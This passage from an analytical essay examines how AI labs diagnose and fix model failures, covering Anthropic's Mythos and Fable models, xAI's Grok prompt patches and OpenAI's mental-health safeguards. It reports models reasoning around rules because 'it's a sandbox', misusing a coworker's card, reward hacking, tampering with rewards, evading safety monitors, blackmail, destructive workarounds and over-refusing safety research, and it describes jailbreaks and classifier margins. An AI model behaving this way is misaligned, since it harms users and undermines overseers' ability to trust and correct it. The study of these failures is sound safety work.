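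The decision also complicates OpenAI's lesson about testers. People who tried GPT-4o had doubts about it even though the automated tests looked good. Anthropic employees who used Mythos 5 preferred the version the company now regrets choosing, while the automated test results were slightly better for the other version. A general rule of giving testers' impressions more weight would have helped OpenAI but made Anthropic's mistake more likely. The two cases don't flatly contradict each other, however, because the Anthropic employees were judging usability. A lab can learn more from testers if it asks them separately whether a model is pleasant to use and whether its behavior worries them.

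After the incidents, Anthropic tested its suspicion more directly. It took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, continued training it with more alignment environments, and compared the result with the released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same copy. The test used 12 simulated scenarios designed to draw out biased reasoning, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where lower was better.

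| Model | Mean score for biased reasoning | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Same copy after training with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Because the training was forked at the midpoint, nothing that happened before then can explain the gap between 2.8 and 4.1. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a comparison this well controlled. Biased reasoning fell along both paths, by about 2.4 points with the extra environments and about 1.1 points in the released model. Leaving the environments out therefore didn't make Mythos 5 worse than it had been halfway through training, but the model probably would have improved more with them.

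Anthropic is now reasonably confident that the removal was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to making Mythos 5 unusually misaligned compared with more recent models. The experiment partly supports that view. The new environments were more numerous and varied than the early ones the company had dropped, so the result shows what good alignment environments can do but only suggests what the early ones would have done. Anthropic also reports only one model for each path. Grading more answers would measure those two models more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much a second pair would differ by chance.

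The new test also shows how a summary can hide a decline in one kind of behavior. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 for biased reasoning, compared with about 2.4 for Mythos Preview, a larger gap than "slightly behind" suggests. Part of that gap may arise because Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit biased reasoning from models including Mythos 5. But several older models did worse, with means up to about 5.9.

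### Why Anthropic found no single cause

The forked training can't explain why the midway copy already scored 5.2. A remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for headaches. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the habit and found no single root cause.

One possibility was that reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning. If so, the habit should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which a model recognized a rule and then argued its way around it. In the most common form, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. The classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% near the end.

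This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out. A few environments could have rewarded biased reasoning while many others discouraged it, and the average would still have fallen. These mild cases may also have little to do with severe ones. The classifier flagged about 2.5% of episodes throughout the training of Mythos 5.1, yet that model had the lowest mean score for severe biased reasoning, about 1.6.

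Staff also searched for the excuse Mythos 5 had used in the incident, that nothing around it was real. They found it mostly in tasks where models operate mock websites or applications. Some of these tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable, and models responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In one task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a coworker's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) anyway.

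In the affected types of task, Mythos 5 justified bad behavior in this way in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late. The early figure is far higher than any other Anthropic published, but Anthropic gave only late figures for the other models, so we can't tell whether a high start was unusual. Opus 5 had a higher late rate than Mythos 5, at 0.21%, but scored much better for biased reasoning. If this behavior in training were the main cause of biased reasoning, we would expect Opus 5 to have scored worse.

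Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulations. This would explain the form of Mythos 5's excuses, but not why Mythos 5 was worse than other Claude models, unless its training differed from theirs in some relevant way.

A lab can also test a suspected cause by trying to produce the failure on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had earned rewards by cheating or could have. In simulations based partly on recent incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before that training, the model didn't misbehave as much. In a simplified version of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, a variant of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

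These experiments are good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to this kind of behavior, but weaker evidence that it did so in Mythos 5, which was one of the eight models that never attacked Hugging Face in the simulation. The experiments also used 80 environments chosen for their faults, a much higher concentration than in a normal training mix, and nobody knows how quickly the effect fades as that concentration falls. Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the only cause of the misalignment in its incidents.

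Improvements in newer models don't show what caused the failure either. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had mean scores of about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic staff probably hadn't tuned them to pass a test for biased reasoning, because the company hadn't been tracking it closely before the incidents. But Anthropic had repaired faulty environments and expanded its alignment training, and either change could have helped. Some of the improvement could also come from newer Claude models being more aware that they are being tested, which Järviniemi and colleagues noticed.

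Researchers outside the lab can't resolve this by studying transcripts alone. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favored completing tasks, but note that their evidence is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Testing whether part of the training caused a failure requires training another model without that part, and only Anthropic can do that for Claude. Anthropic could make its explanation easier for others to check. Before training its next model, it could publish how much it expects a given set of alignment environments to reduce biased reasoning, and then report the result whether or not it matches the prediction.

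## Fixes that fit the incident too closely

A lab can find the right cause of a failure and still fix only the behavior seen in the incident. The fix then works when staff rerun the incident but fails on a similar case. This can happen whether the lab changes the model's instructions, its training or its tests.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when users tag it on the social network X, so its failures are unusually easy to see. In 2025, xAI responded to several of these failures by changing Grok's system prompt.

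On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI restored the earlier prompt and said it would publish its prompts. The company also promised stricter review of prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. A week later, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about South Africa.

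The review was meant to stop individual employees from changing the prompt without approval. In July, unwanted instructions reached Grok by another route. In a statement reposted in full as *Groks instructies*, xAI traces the failure to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, in code that prepares Grok's input. The update added a block of outdated instructions to Grok's existing ones. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed bad responses on the morning of July 8 but didn't switch Grok off on X until 3:13 that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. A review of prompt edits alone could easily miss a fault like this.

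To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and blamed three lines. One read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two look harmless. They were instructions to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI found that these lines led Grok to match the hate in a hateful thread.

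The experiments were worth doing because the obvious explanation was a different line. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to an instruction from the previous weekend not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that line on July 8. If xAI's later diagnosis is right, stopping there would have left the three more harmful lines in place.

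xAI deleted the whole block, removed the old code and added monitoring and release checks. It also tested the system again, partly by simulating the posts and threads that had set Grok off. That was a necessary check, but a weak one if staff had used the same threads to identify the three lines, since Grok would then be almost certain to pass once the lines were gone.

Within a week, xAI was dealing with related faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model, which has none, searched the web and found a meme about "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted the bad instructions, but any model with a search tool could still read about the incident online. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI added a prompt line for each problem (Willison, 2025). In one, it told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching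 for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first version had left a gap.

The other line told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. In November, xAI added a similar instruction to the prompt. Three days later, according to The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, Grok was telling users on X that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. The instruction was about relying on Musk's opinions, so it didn't cover Grok's praise of him. The Verge also reported that Grok was still producing some Holocaust denial.

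Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", but Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began around the time of the Grok 4.1 update. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, that model's safety report showed a marked rise in sycophancy. The new model probably doesn't fully explain the praise, though, because the private version of Grok's reply to The Verge's reporter was that James had the better physique.

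A fix can also apply in too few places. In January 2026, after Grok had produced many sexualized images of real people, X announced limits on what Grok could post publicly. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* found that the public account had improved but the chatbot still made such images. Nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves, and Grok complied with 45 of their first 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*.

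*Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that users got Grok to repeat inflammatory text from their profiles in August 2026. Grok had behaved similarly in July 2025, when it echoed the threads it was replying to. The similarity doesn't prove that the July 2025 repair had failed, because xAI had changed both the model and the prompt since then.

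News coverage is also a biased sample, because reporters rarely write about questions that Grok now answers properly, so we can't calculate from these incidents how often xAI's fixes worked. But in these incidents, xAI wrote instructions for questions that users had already asked, then needed new instructions for slightly different questions.

### Training on examples of the failure

Further training can weaken a bad tendency instead of just suppressing it, but a model learns whatever its examples have in common, which may not be what the lab intended. Suppose a lab collects 200 dangerous questions about medicine doses, all from worried parents, and trains the model to answer them carefully. The model could do well on all 200 by learning to be careful about doses or by learning to be careful with worried parents. Only the first would lead it to take the same care with a nurse's four-word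 question. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse a request in one wording may not refuse it in another, even if every training example was correct.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, calls this kind of failure proxy misalignment. Each example looks fine alone, but the collection is biased or unbalanced, and the model draws the wrong general rule from it. Anthropic says a lab training refusals needs diverse examples of both requests to refuse and requests to answer, in the right balance.

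The company's models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in existing training data on safe behavior by AI agents, which made the models more likely to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They confirmed the cause by showing that these features affected the refusal rate. They then corrected the balance without adding any AI safety research to the training data, although the obvious fix would have been to add a few hundred of the refused requests with helpful answers.

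That makes the result easier to interpret, because if refusals of safety research fell after the change, the model couldn't simply have memorized new examples of safety research. The obvious fix might have passed a test made of safety research requests while leaving the model just as likely to refuse prompts in the same style about other subjects.

Models seem to generalize better from examples that distinguish the feature that matters from the one the model has learned instead. In the dose case, these would include dangerous questions from people who aren't parents and harmless questions from worried parents. Which examples are chosen matters more than how many, as Xue and colleagues found with false refusals.

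Anthropic took a similar approach after early internal use of Mythos Preview, when staff saw the model take destructive or unauthorized steps to get past obstacles. The company added training environments that provoked and penalized four kinds of conduct:

- giving itself more access than it should have
- destructive cleanup
- destructive workarounds
- going beyond the task without good reason

In some training examples, the model took over after the misbehavior had already happened, so that it could learn to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse.

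Staff deliberately made these environments unlike both their alignment tests and the internal work in which they had seen the problem, so any improvement in that work would have to come from a lesson that carried over. However, training on close copies of the failure would probably have reduced it faster where staff had already seen it. Anthropic is also not sure it fixed the whole cause. It thinks missing coverage in training was an important reason for the behavior, but that mistakes in building other environments may have contributed.

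### Rewards that measure a stand-in

A training reward can only score what a grader can detect, which is often just a proxy for what the lab wants. An honest model says when it is unsure, so a model can game a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats, as Mythos Preview did before the February 2026 rollback. Anthropic noticed that the model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had learned this from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer.

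A hypothetical scoring rule shows why a model would add so many caveats. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of them wrong, and the grader gives a point if the wrong claim has a caveat. A model that adds a caveat only to the claim it thinks is wrong, and picks the right one 70% of the time, scores 0.7 points on average, while a model that adds a caveat to all ten always gets the full point.

The lab could deduct c points for each needless caveat. Picking one claim would then score 0.7 − 0.3c on average, and adding ten caveats would score 1 − 9c, so picking one claim scores higher when c is above about 0.035. If c is above about 2.3, however, the model scores highest by adding no caveats. A wide range of penalties would therefore work, provided the model can predict to some extent where it might be wrong. A model that could only guess would pick correctly 10% of the time, and any penalty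 high enough to stop it from adding ten caveats (above about 0.11 points) would also make adding none its best option.

When Anthropic discovered the habits, it could have continued training and penalized long disclaimers and the word "reviewer". The model might then have learned to write for an imaginary reviewer without mentioning one. Anthropic avoided that risk by discarding three days of training, but it lost whatever useful things the model had learned in that time.

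The rollback dealt with two specific habits and did not stop reward hacking in general. In its April update, Anthropic reported that it had still seen some familiar reward hacking in Mythos Preview's training, and that it had mitigated the direct effects but not eliminated them. Its new environments against destructive behavior reward the model only for avoiding that behavior. They give no credit for finishing the task, since such credit might have taught the model to misbehave less visibly.

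### Tests built from past incidents

A lab can add an incident to the tests it runs before every launch, so that the same failure can't return unnoticed. But a pass becomes weaker evidence of good behavior as the lab's training comes to resemble the test.

Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The most obvious way to spoil a test is to train directly on it. Anthropic keeps the public test sets it uses out of its training data by searching for canary strings, unique bits of text that mark a document as test material. It also says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training.

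Staff can spoil a test without training on it, by trying many fixes and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on a 50-case test, and staff try 20 fixes that have no effect. With each fix, the model has about a 5% chance of failing five or fewer cases, which would look as if the fix had at least halved the failure rate. The chance that at least one of the 20 fixes looks that good is about 63%.

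Training can also affect the evidence that a test relies on. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is considering, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. The company doesn't know how much the error changed the final model.

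Anthropic separates training from evaluation, much as statisticians split their data, so that its tests remain reliable evidence of whether a fix works. After an incident, staff build a simple, fixed test that recreates the problem and try their fixes on it. They train each fix on data that come from a different source and don't resemble the test. They use audits and monitoring only as a final check, not for training or for choosing between versions of a fix.

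This is a sensible arrangement, but the final check also becomes less reliable with use, though more slowly. Anthropic acknowledges that it acts on what its audits and monitors find, so their results influence training indirectly. If an audit finds a problem and the lab keeps working until a later audit finds nothing, the model may have improved, or it may now fail in a way the audit misses. A lab can trust the last result more if it has repeated this process fewer times.

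A model may also recognize the test. News stories and published transcripts of an incident can end up in later models' training data, and newer Claude models already mention more often that they may be in a test. A model trained on accounts of a famous failure may avoid that failure without having changed in any other way. Failing the test is still informative, because a model that gets the answer wrong after having had the chance to learn it clearly has a problem.

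### Narrow training with wider effects

Training aimed at one behavior can change others. Anthropic uses the term "emergent misalignment" for cases in which training encourages one form of bad behavior, perhaps a fairly harmless one, and the model then behaves badly in a different, possibly more dangerous way.

For example, the model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 faulty environments would tamper with its own reward and give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The environments had rewarded cheating on particular tasks, and the model would then do harm for a high score on other tasks too.

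After an incident, a lab may build new training environments in a hurry. If a model can earn the reward in one of them by faking the desired conduct, the fix will teach it to cheat. The model could then do better on the test based on the incident while becoming less trustworthy on other tasks.

It is less clear how likely this is after a single small fix. Anthropic's researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models, but they did not find that small changes to the company's normal training easily produced subtle or coherent misalignment. They used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic warns that the finding may not hold for the much more capable Mythos Preview. Milder side effects seem more likely, such as the notes to an absent reviewer or the goblins that spread from one ChatGPT personality to the others.

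Labs can look for the dangerous kind of training data before it does damage. When Anthropic tested its training monitor, the monitor reliably detected every dataset taken from earlier research on emergent misalignment and about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Those were known examples, so the monitor may do worse on new ones. It missed one hack because of another safeguard, inoculation prompting, which is meant to limit the harm if a model learns a bad behavior by describing that behavior as allowed in the training prompt. Because the prompt described the hack as permissible, the monitor didn't flag it.

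A line in a system prompt can have wider effects too. The day after Grok began posting replies about "white genocide", it cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust. xAI did not confirm the connection.

### When a narrow patch is the right choice

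Narrow patches are quick and easy to make, and waiting for a thorough fix would often do more harm. In February 2025, Grok 3 answered a question about who in the United States deserved the death penalty by naming Donald Trump. According to The Decoder, xAI quickly added a prompt line that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject, and said a permanent fix would follow once it had found the cause. xAI had little reason to let Grok keep giving such answers in the meantime.

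A brittle patch can still be worth having while a thorough fix is under way. Suppose a fault produces 50 bad answers a day and the thorough fix will take 40 days. A patch that catches 70% of them from the start will prevent 1,400 of the 2,000 that users would otherwise receive.

Some faults are also narrow. A model that searches the web for its own surname may need little more than an instruction not to. Anthropic considers it reasonable to fix simple problems, such as refusing too much or too little, by training on more examples of the relevant requests. It saves its most intensive investigations for subtler problems. One was blackmail by Claude models working as agents. Anthropic traces this behavior to pretraining and took several months to address it, using data very unlike the test that had revealed it. Anthropic has deliberately left some other behaviors alone, including whistleblowing,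 because it hasn't studied their causes well enough to trust a fix. A lab can't always wait until it understands the causes when users are getting dangerous answers.

Removing a patch may also fail to restore the old behavior, so staff should check that it does. In February 2025, a line in Grok's prompt briefly kept it from giving results that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). After the company removed the line, Grok's answers to the same questions remained softer than before, and tests in April still found a difference. Something besides that line had probably changed, perhaps the model or a filter.

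Temporary patches also tend to stay. In July 2025, xAI wrote in Grok 4's prompt that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. In November, xAI was still adding prompt instructions about Musk's beliefs. It may have kept them only as a precaution, but once a patch hides a failure, a company has less reason to hurry with the permanent fix. A lab can counter this by giving every patch an owner and an expiry date that applies unless somebody renews the patch.

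### Testing a fix on cases it has never met

A lab can find out whether a patch is brittle by testing it on held-out variants of the incident, which are related cases that nobody used to design the fix. The variants should differ from the incident in kind. If staff reword the original case 100 times, use 80 versions to build the fix and save 20 for testing, even a brittle patch may pass all 20 because they are so similar to the other 80.

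After the July 2025 failure, a lab could have listed the ways hateful text might reach Grok and used only some of them to design the fix. The failure rates below are invented.

| Test case | Used to design the fix? | No fix | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threads | Yes | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded threads | Yes | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| Hateful text in a user's profile | No | 55% | 52% | 9% |
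| Hateful text in a search result | No | 50% | 47% | 8% |
| Threads in another language | No | 57% | 31% | 6% |

If staff looked only at the threads, they would have no reason to prefer Fix B and might even choose Fix A. The held-out cases show that Fix A does almost nothing when the text arrives by another route. Twenty cases of each kind would be enough to see this, since Fix A would fail about ten of the profile cases and Fix B about two.

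Suppose a sound fix has a 99% chance of passing a rerun of the original incident and a brittle patch has a 95% chance. If staff initially thought the two were equally likely, a pass would raise their confidence that the fix was sound from 50% to only 51%. If a sound fix has a 90% chance of passing the held-out tests and a brittle patch has a 10% chance, passing those tests would raise their confidence to 90%.

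Someone who didn't build the fix should write the held-out cases, since its designers tend to think of the variants they have already covered. The cases stop being held out once staff use them to improve the fix. If Fix A fails on user profiles and the team adds a rule about profiles, the next test needs a route the team hasn't considered, such as text inside an image.

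## Fixes that reach too far

A fix that passes every held-out variant of an incident can still be a bad one if it also blocks many harmless requests. Labs are most likely to overblock when the harm is rare and frightening, because everyone at the company can picture the disaster, while the lost answers are spread across thousands of users, one each.

### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a request has a probability p of leading to harm. Let H be the cost of that harm and C the cost of a false refusal. Answering the request has an expected cost of pH. Blocking it costs C if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, or

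p > C/(C + H)

If refusing a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, a lab should block only requests that are more likely than not to cause harm. If allowing the harmful request is 999 times as bad, the lab should block any request with more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm. Nearly all the blocked requests may then be harmless, so a large number of false refusals doesn't prove that a lab has overcorrected.

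When harmful requests are rare, a safety classifier can flag many harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Among ten million requests, it will flag 95 harmful ones and 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 1,050 is harmful. Blocking everything it flags makes sense only if the harm prevented is at least 1,050 times as bad as a false refusal.

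| Classifier | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, out of ten million | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Better at catching harm | 99 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,010 |
| Better at sparing harmless requests | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Same classifier, stricter threshold | 98 | 299,997 | 1 in 3,060 |

The last row shows roughly what happens when a lab responds to a scare by tightening its existing classifier. Suppose letting one harmful request through is 10,000 times as bad as one false refusal. One flag in 3,060 is right, so the blocks as a whole still look worthwhile. But the stricter threshold caught only three more harmful requests while adding about 200,000 false refusals, and those refusals do nearly seven times as much harm as the three catches prevent. A lab deciding whether to tighten a filter should therefore look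 at the requests it would newly block, not at the average of everything the filter blocks.

Both C and H are easy to misjudge. H should include only harm that the block prevents, so it is small if the person could get the same help from another model. The rule also assumes that blocking a dangerous request does no harm. That is about right for a request to write ransomware, but a bare refusal may leave someone who is thinking about suicide worse off. If refusing does harm R to such a person, the threshold rises to C/(C + H − R), and when R is as large as H, the lab should never simply refuse.

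### The margin around Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of trusted partners, but has much stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

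Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers strict on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology the classifiers blocked almost everything.

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because much of the work is dual use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. Both search software for vulnerabilities (weaknesses), defenders to repair them and attackers to write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic sorts such requests into four categories.

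| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorized break-in tests | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

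The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers into allowing a forbidden request. A weak jailbreak may get answers only to requests in the margin, and those answers are mostly harmless.

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes genuine blocks, so the share of sessions with a false refusal must be lower. However, an average over all users doesn't show how often the safeguards affect people whose work falls inside the margin. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back to the older model, the average would be 4% even though no biologist could use Fable 5 for biology. Outside tests suggest something close to this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, saw Fable 5 fall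 back on about 8% of the company's tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

Users soon complained. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before. Karpathy liked the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

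An answer from Opus 4.8 is better than no answer, so the fallback makes a false refusal less harmful, which justifies a wider margin. But a false refusal still does some harm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, and that the original request may then set off the classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory, so a user can lose access to Fable because of text somebody else wrote.

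Anthropic's margin may have been too wide, but the company chose it before launch and expected to narrow it later, so it wasn't an overly broad lesson from an incident. The events three days after the launch are a better example of a reaction.

### One jailbreak and a stricter classifier

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

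Anthropic then tested other models to see how much the jailbreak had exposed. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak had got into the safety margin but not past it, so the margin had worked as intended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other people can check it because most of the models it named are sold to the public.

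It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. It also said a government testing center had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so it is unclear how much protection the new one added.

Under the threshold rule, there was little reason to block this behavior. Anyone could get the same help from another model, so a block would prevent almost no harm. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, on which a technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating. The stricter classifier is easier to defend as a concession that helped get the models back. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Nobody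 had been able to use the model for nearly three weeks, and a few more interrupted debugging sessions are a minor disruption by comparison. But if the main benefit was getting the models back, Anthropic shouldn't count the new classifier as evidence of what keeps people safe from hackers.

### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic began to narrow its biology safeguards in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, adding detailed descriptions of harmless uses. It also asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now mostly get an answer from Fable 5. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to an Opus model.

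The next cut came in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that people using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A classifier can interrupt people less often because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the lab has decided to allow more. Only the first can reduce both mistaken blocks and missed harmful requests. A fall in the number of blocks doesn't show which has happened, so a lab also has to measure how many harmful requests now get through.

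Fable 5.1's system card, the safety document released with the model, says that Anthropic kept a wider margin because the new model is better at hacking, and that its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Many biology and cybersecurity questions put to Fable 5.2, released in November, also go to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access with looser safeguards through programs that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question, so a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart. Checking who is asking lets Anthropic loosen the safeguards for the researcher without changing them for everyone else.

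### When the harm would be catastrophic

Anthropic's strongest case for wide margins concerns biological weapons. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build one, and such a person can disguise the work as ordinary research. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative to a broad block was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, so nobody could have used it for anything. A lab that blocks too much can loosen the filter later, but it can't recall weapon instructions once the model has given them out.

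The threshold rule supports this up to a point. Suppose a pandemic started with a model's help would cost $10 trillion, and a false refusal costs $1. The lab should then block any request with more than a one in ten trillion chance of leading to such a pandemic. Now suppose that one biology request in a million comes from someone building a weapon, and that answering turns failure into success in one of every ten million such cases. The chance is then one in ten trillion, so blocking and answering have the same expected cost. The lab should block all biology requests if weapon builders are ten times as common and answer them if weapon builders are ten times as rare, but nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of ten.

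A dollar may also be far too little for a refusal that delays a new drug. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, made this complaint about Fable 5's restrictions, asking in effect what happens to people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease. If H is large enough, the rule would justify blocking all of biology forever, so a lab that relies on this argument needs a way to find out when the argument is wrong.

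Uncertainty is greatest at launch, which is a good reason to block broadly at first and narrow the blocks later. This works only if the lab keeps learning about the requests it blocks. Otherwise the hot stove effect will keep the lab too cautious, because it won't find out which of those requests were harmless. Anthropic keeps most Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

### ChatGPT and people in distress

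OpenAI's restrictions on conversations about mental health began as a reaction. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the death as a lesson that OpenAI learned the hard way. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denies responsibility for the deaths, and no court had ruled on the claims when the company published *An update on our mental health-related work* in February 2026. By then, a court had coordinated the cases in California, and lawyers had said more were coming.

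In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safeguards by introducing parental controls, offering crisis hotlines more widely, suggesting breaks in long sessions and moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. On October 3 it also updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said the company had now mitigated the serious issues and would relax the restrictions in most cases. Senator Josh Hawley replied by asking whether being restrictive was why ChatGPT had been recommending that children harm themselves, Sherwood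 News reports.

Altman and Hawley could both have been right. A system that is bad at recognizing distress will lecture some people who are fine and miss some who are in danger. Making it stricter means it misses fewer people in danger but lectures more people who are fine.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) compares the October model with the August version of GPT-5. An automated grader scored them on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. The paper also estimates the improvement in real use.

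| Subject | Failures in the August model | Failures in the October model | Drop on the test | Estimated drop in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test and real use both show improvement in all three areas, but in two of them the test shows a bigger improvement. That can happen when a lab trains toward the same definitions its grader applies. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score such as 91% on suicide depends partly on whose judgment the grader follows.

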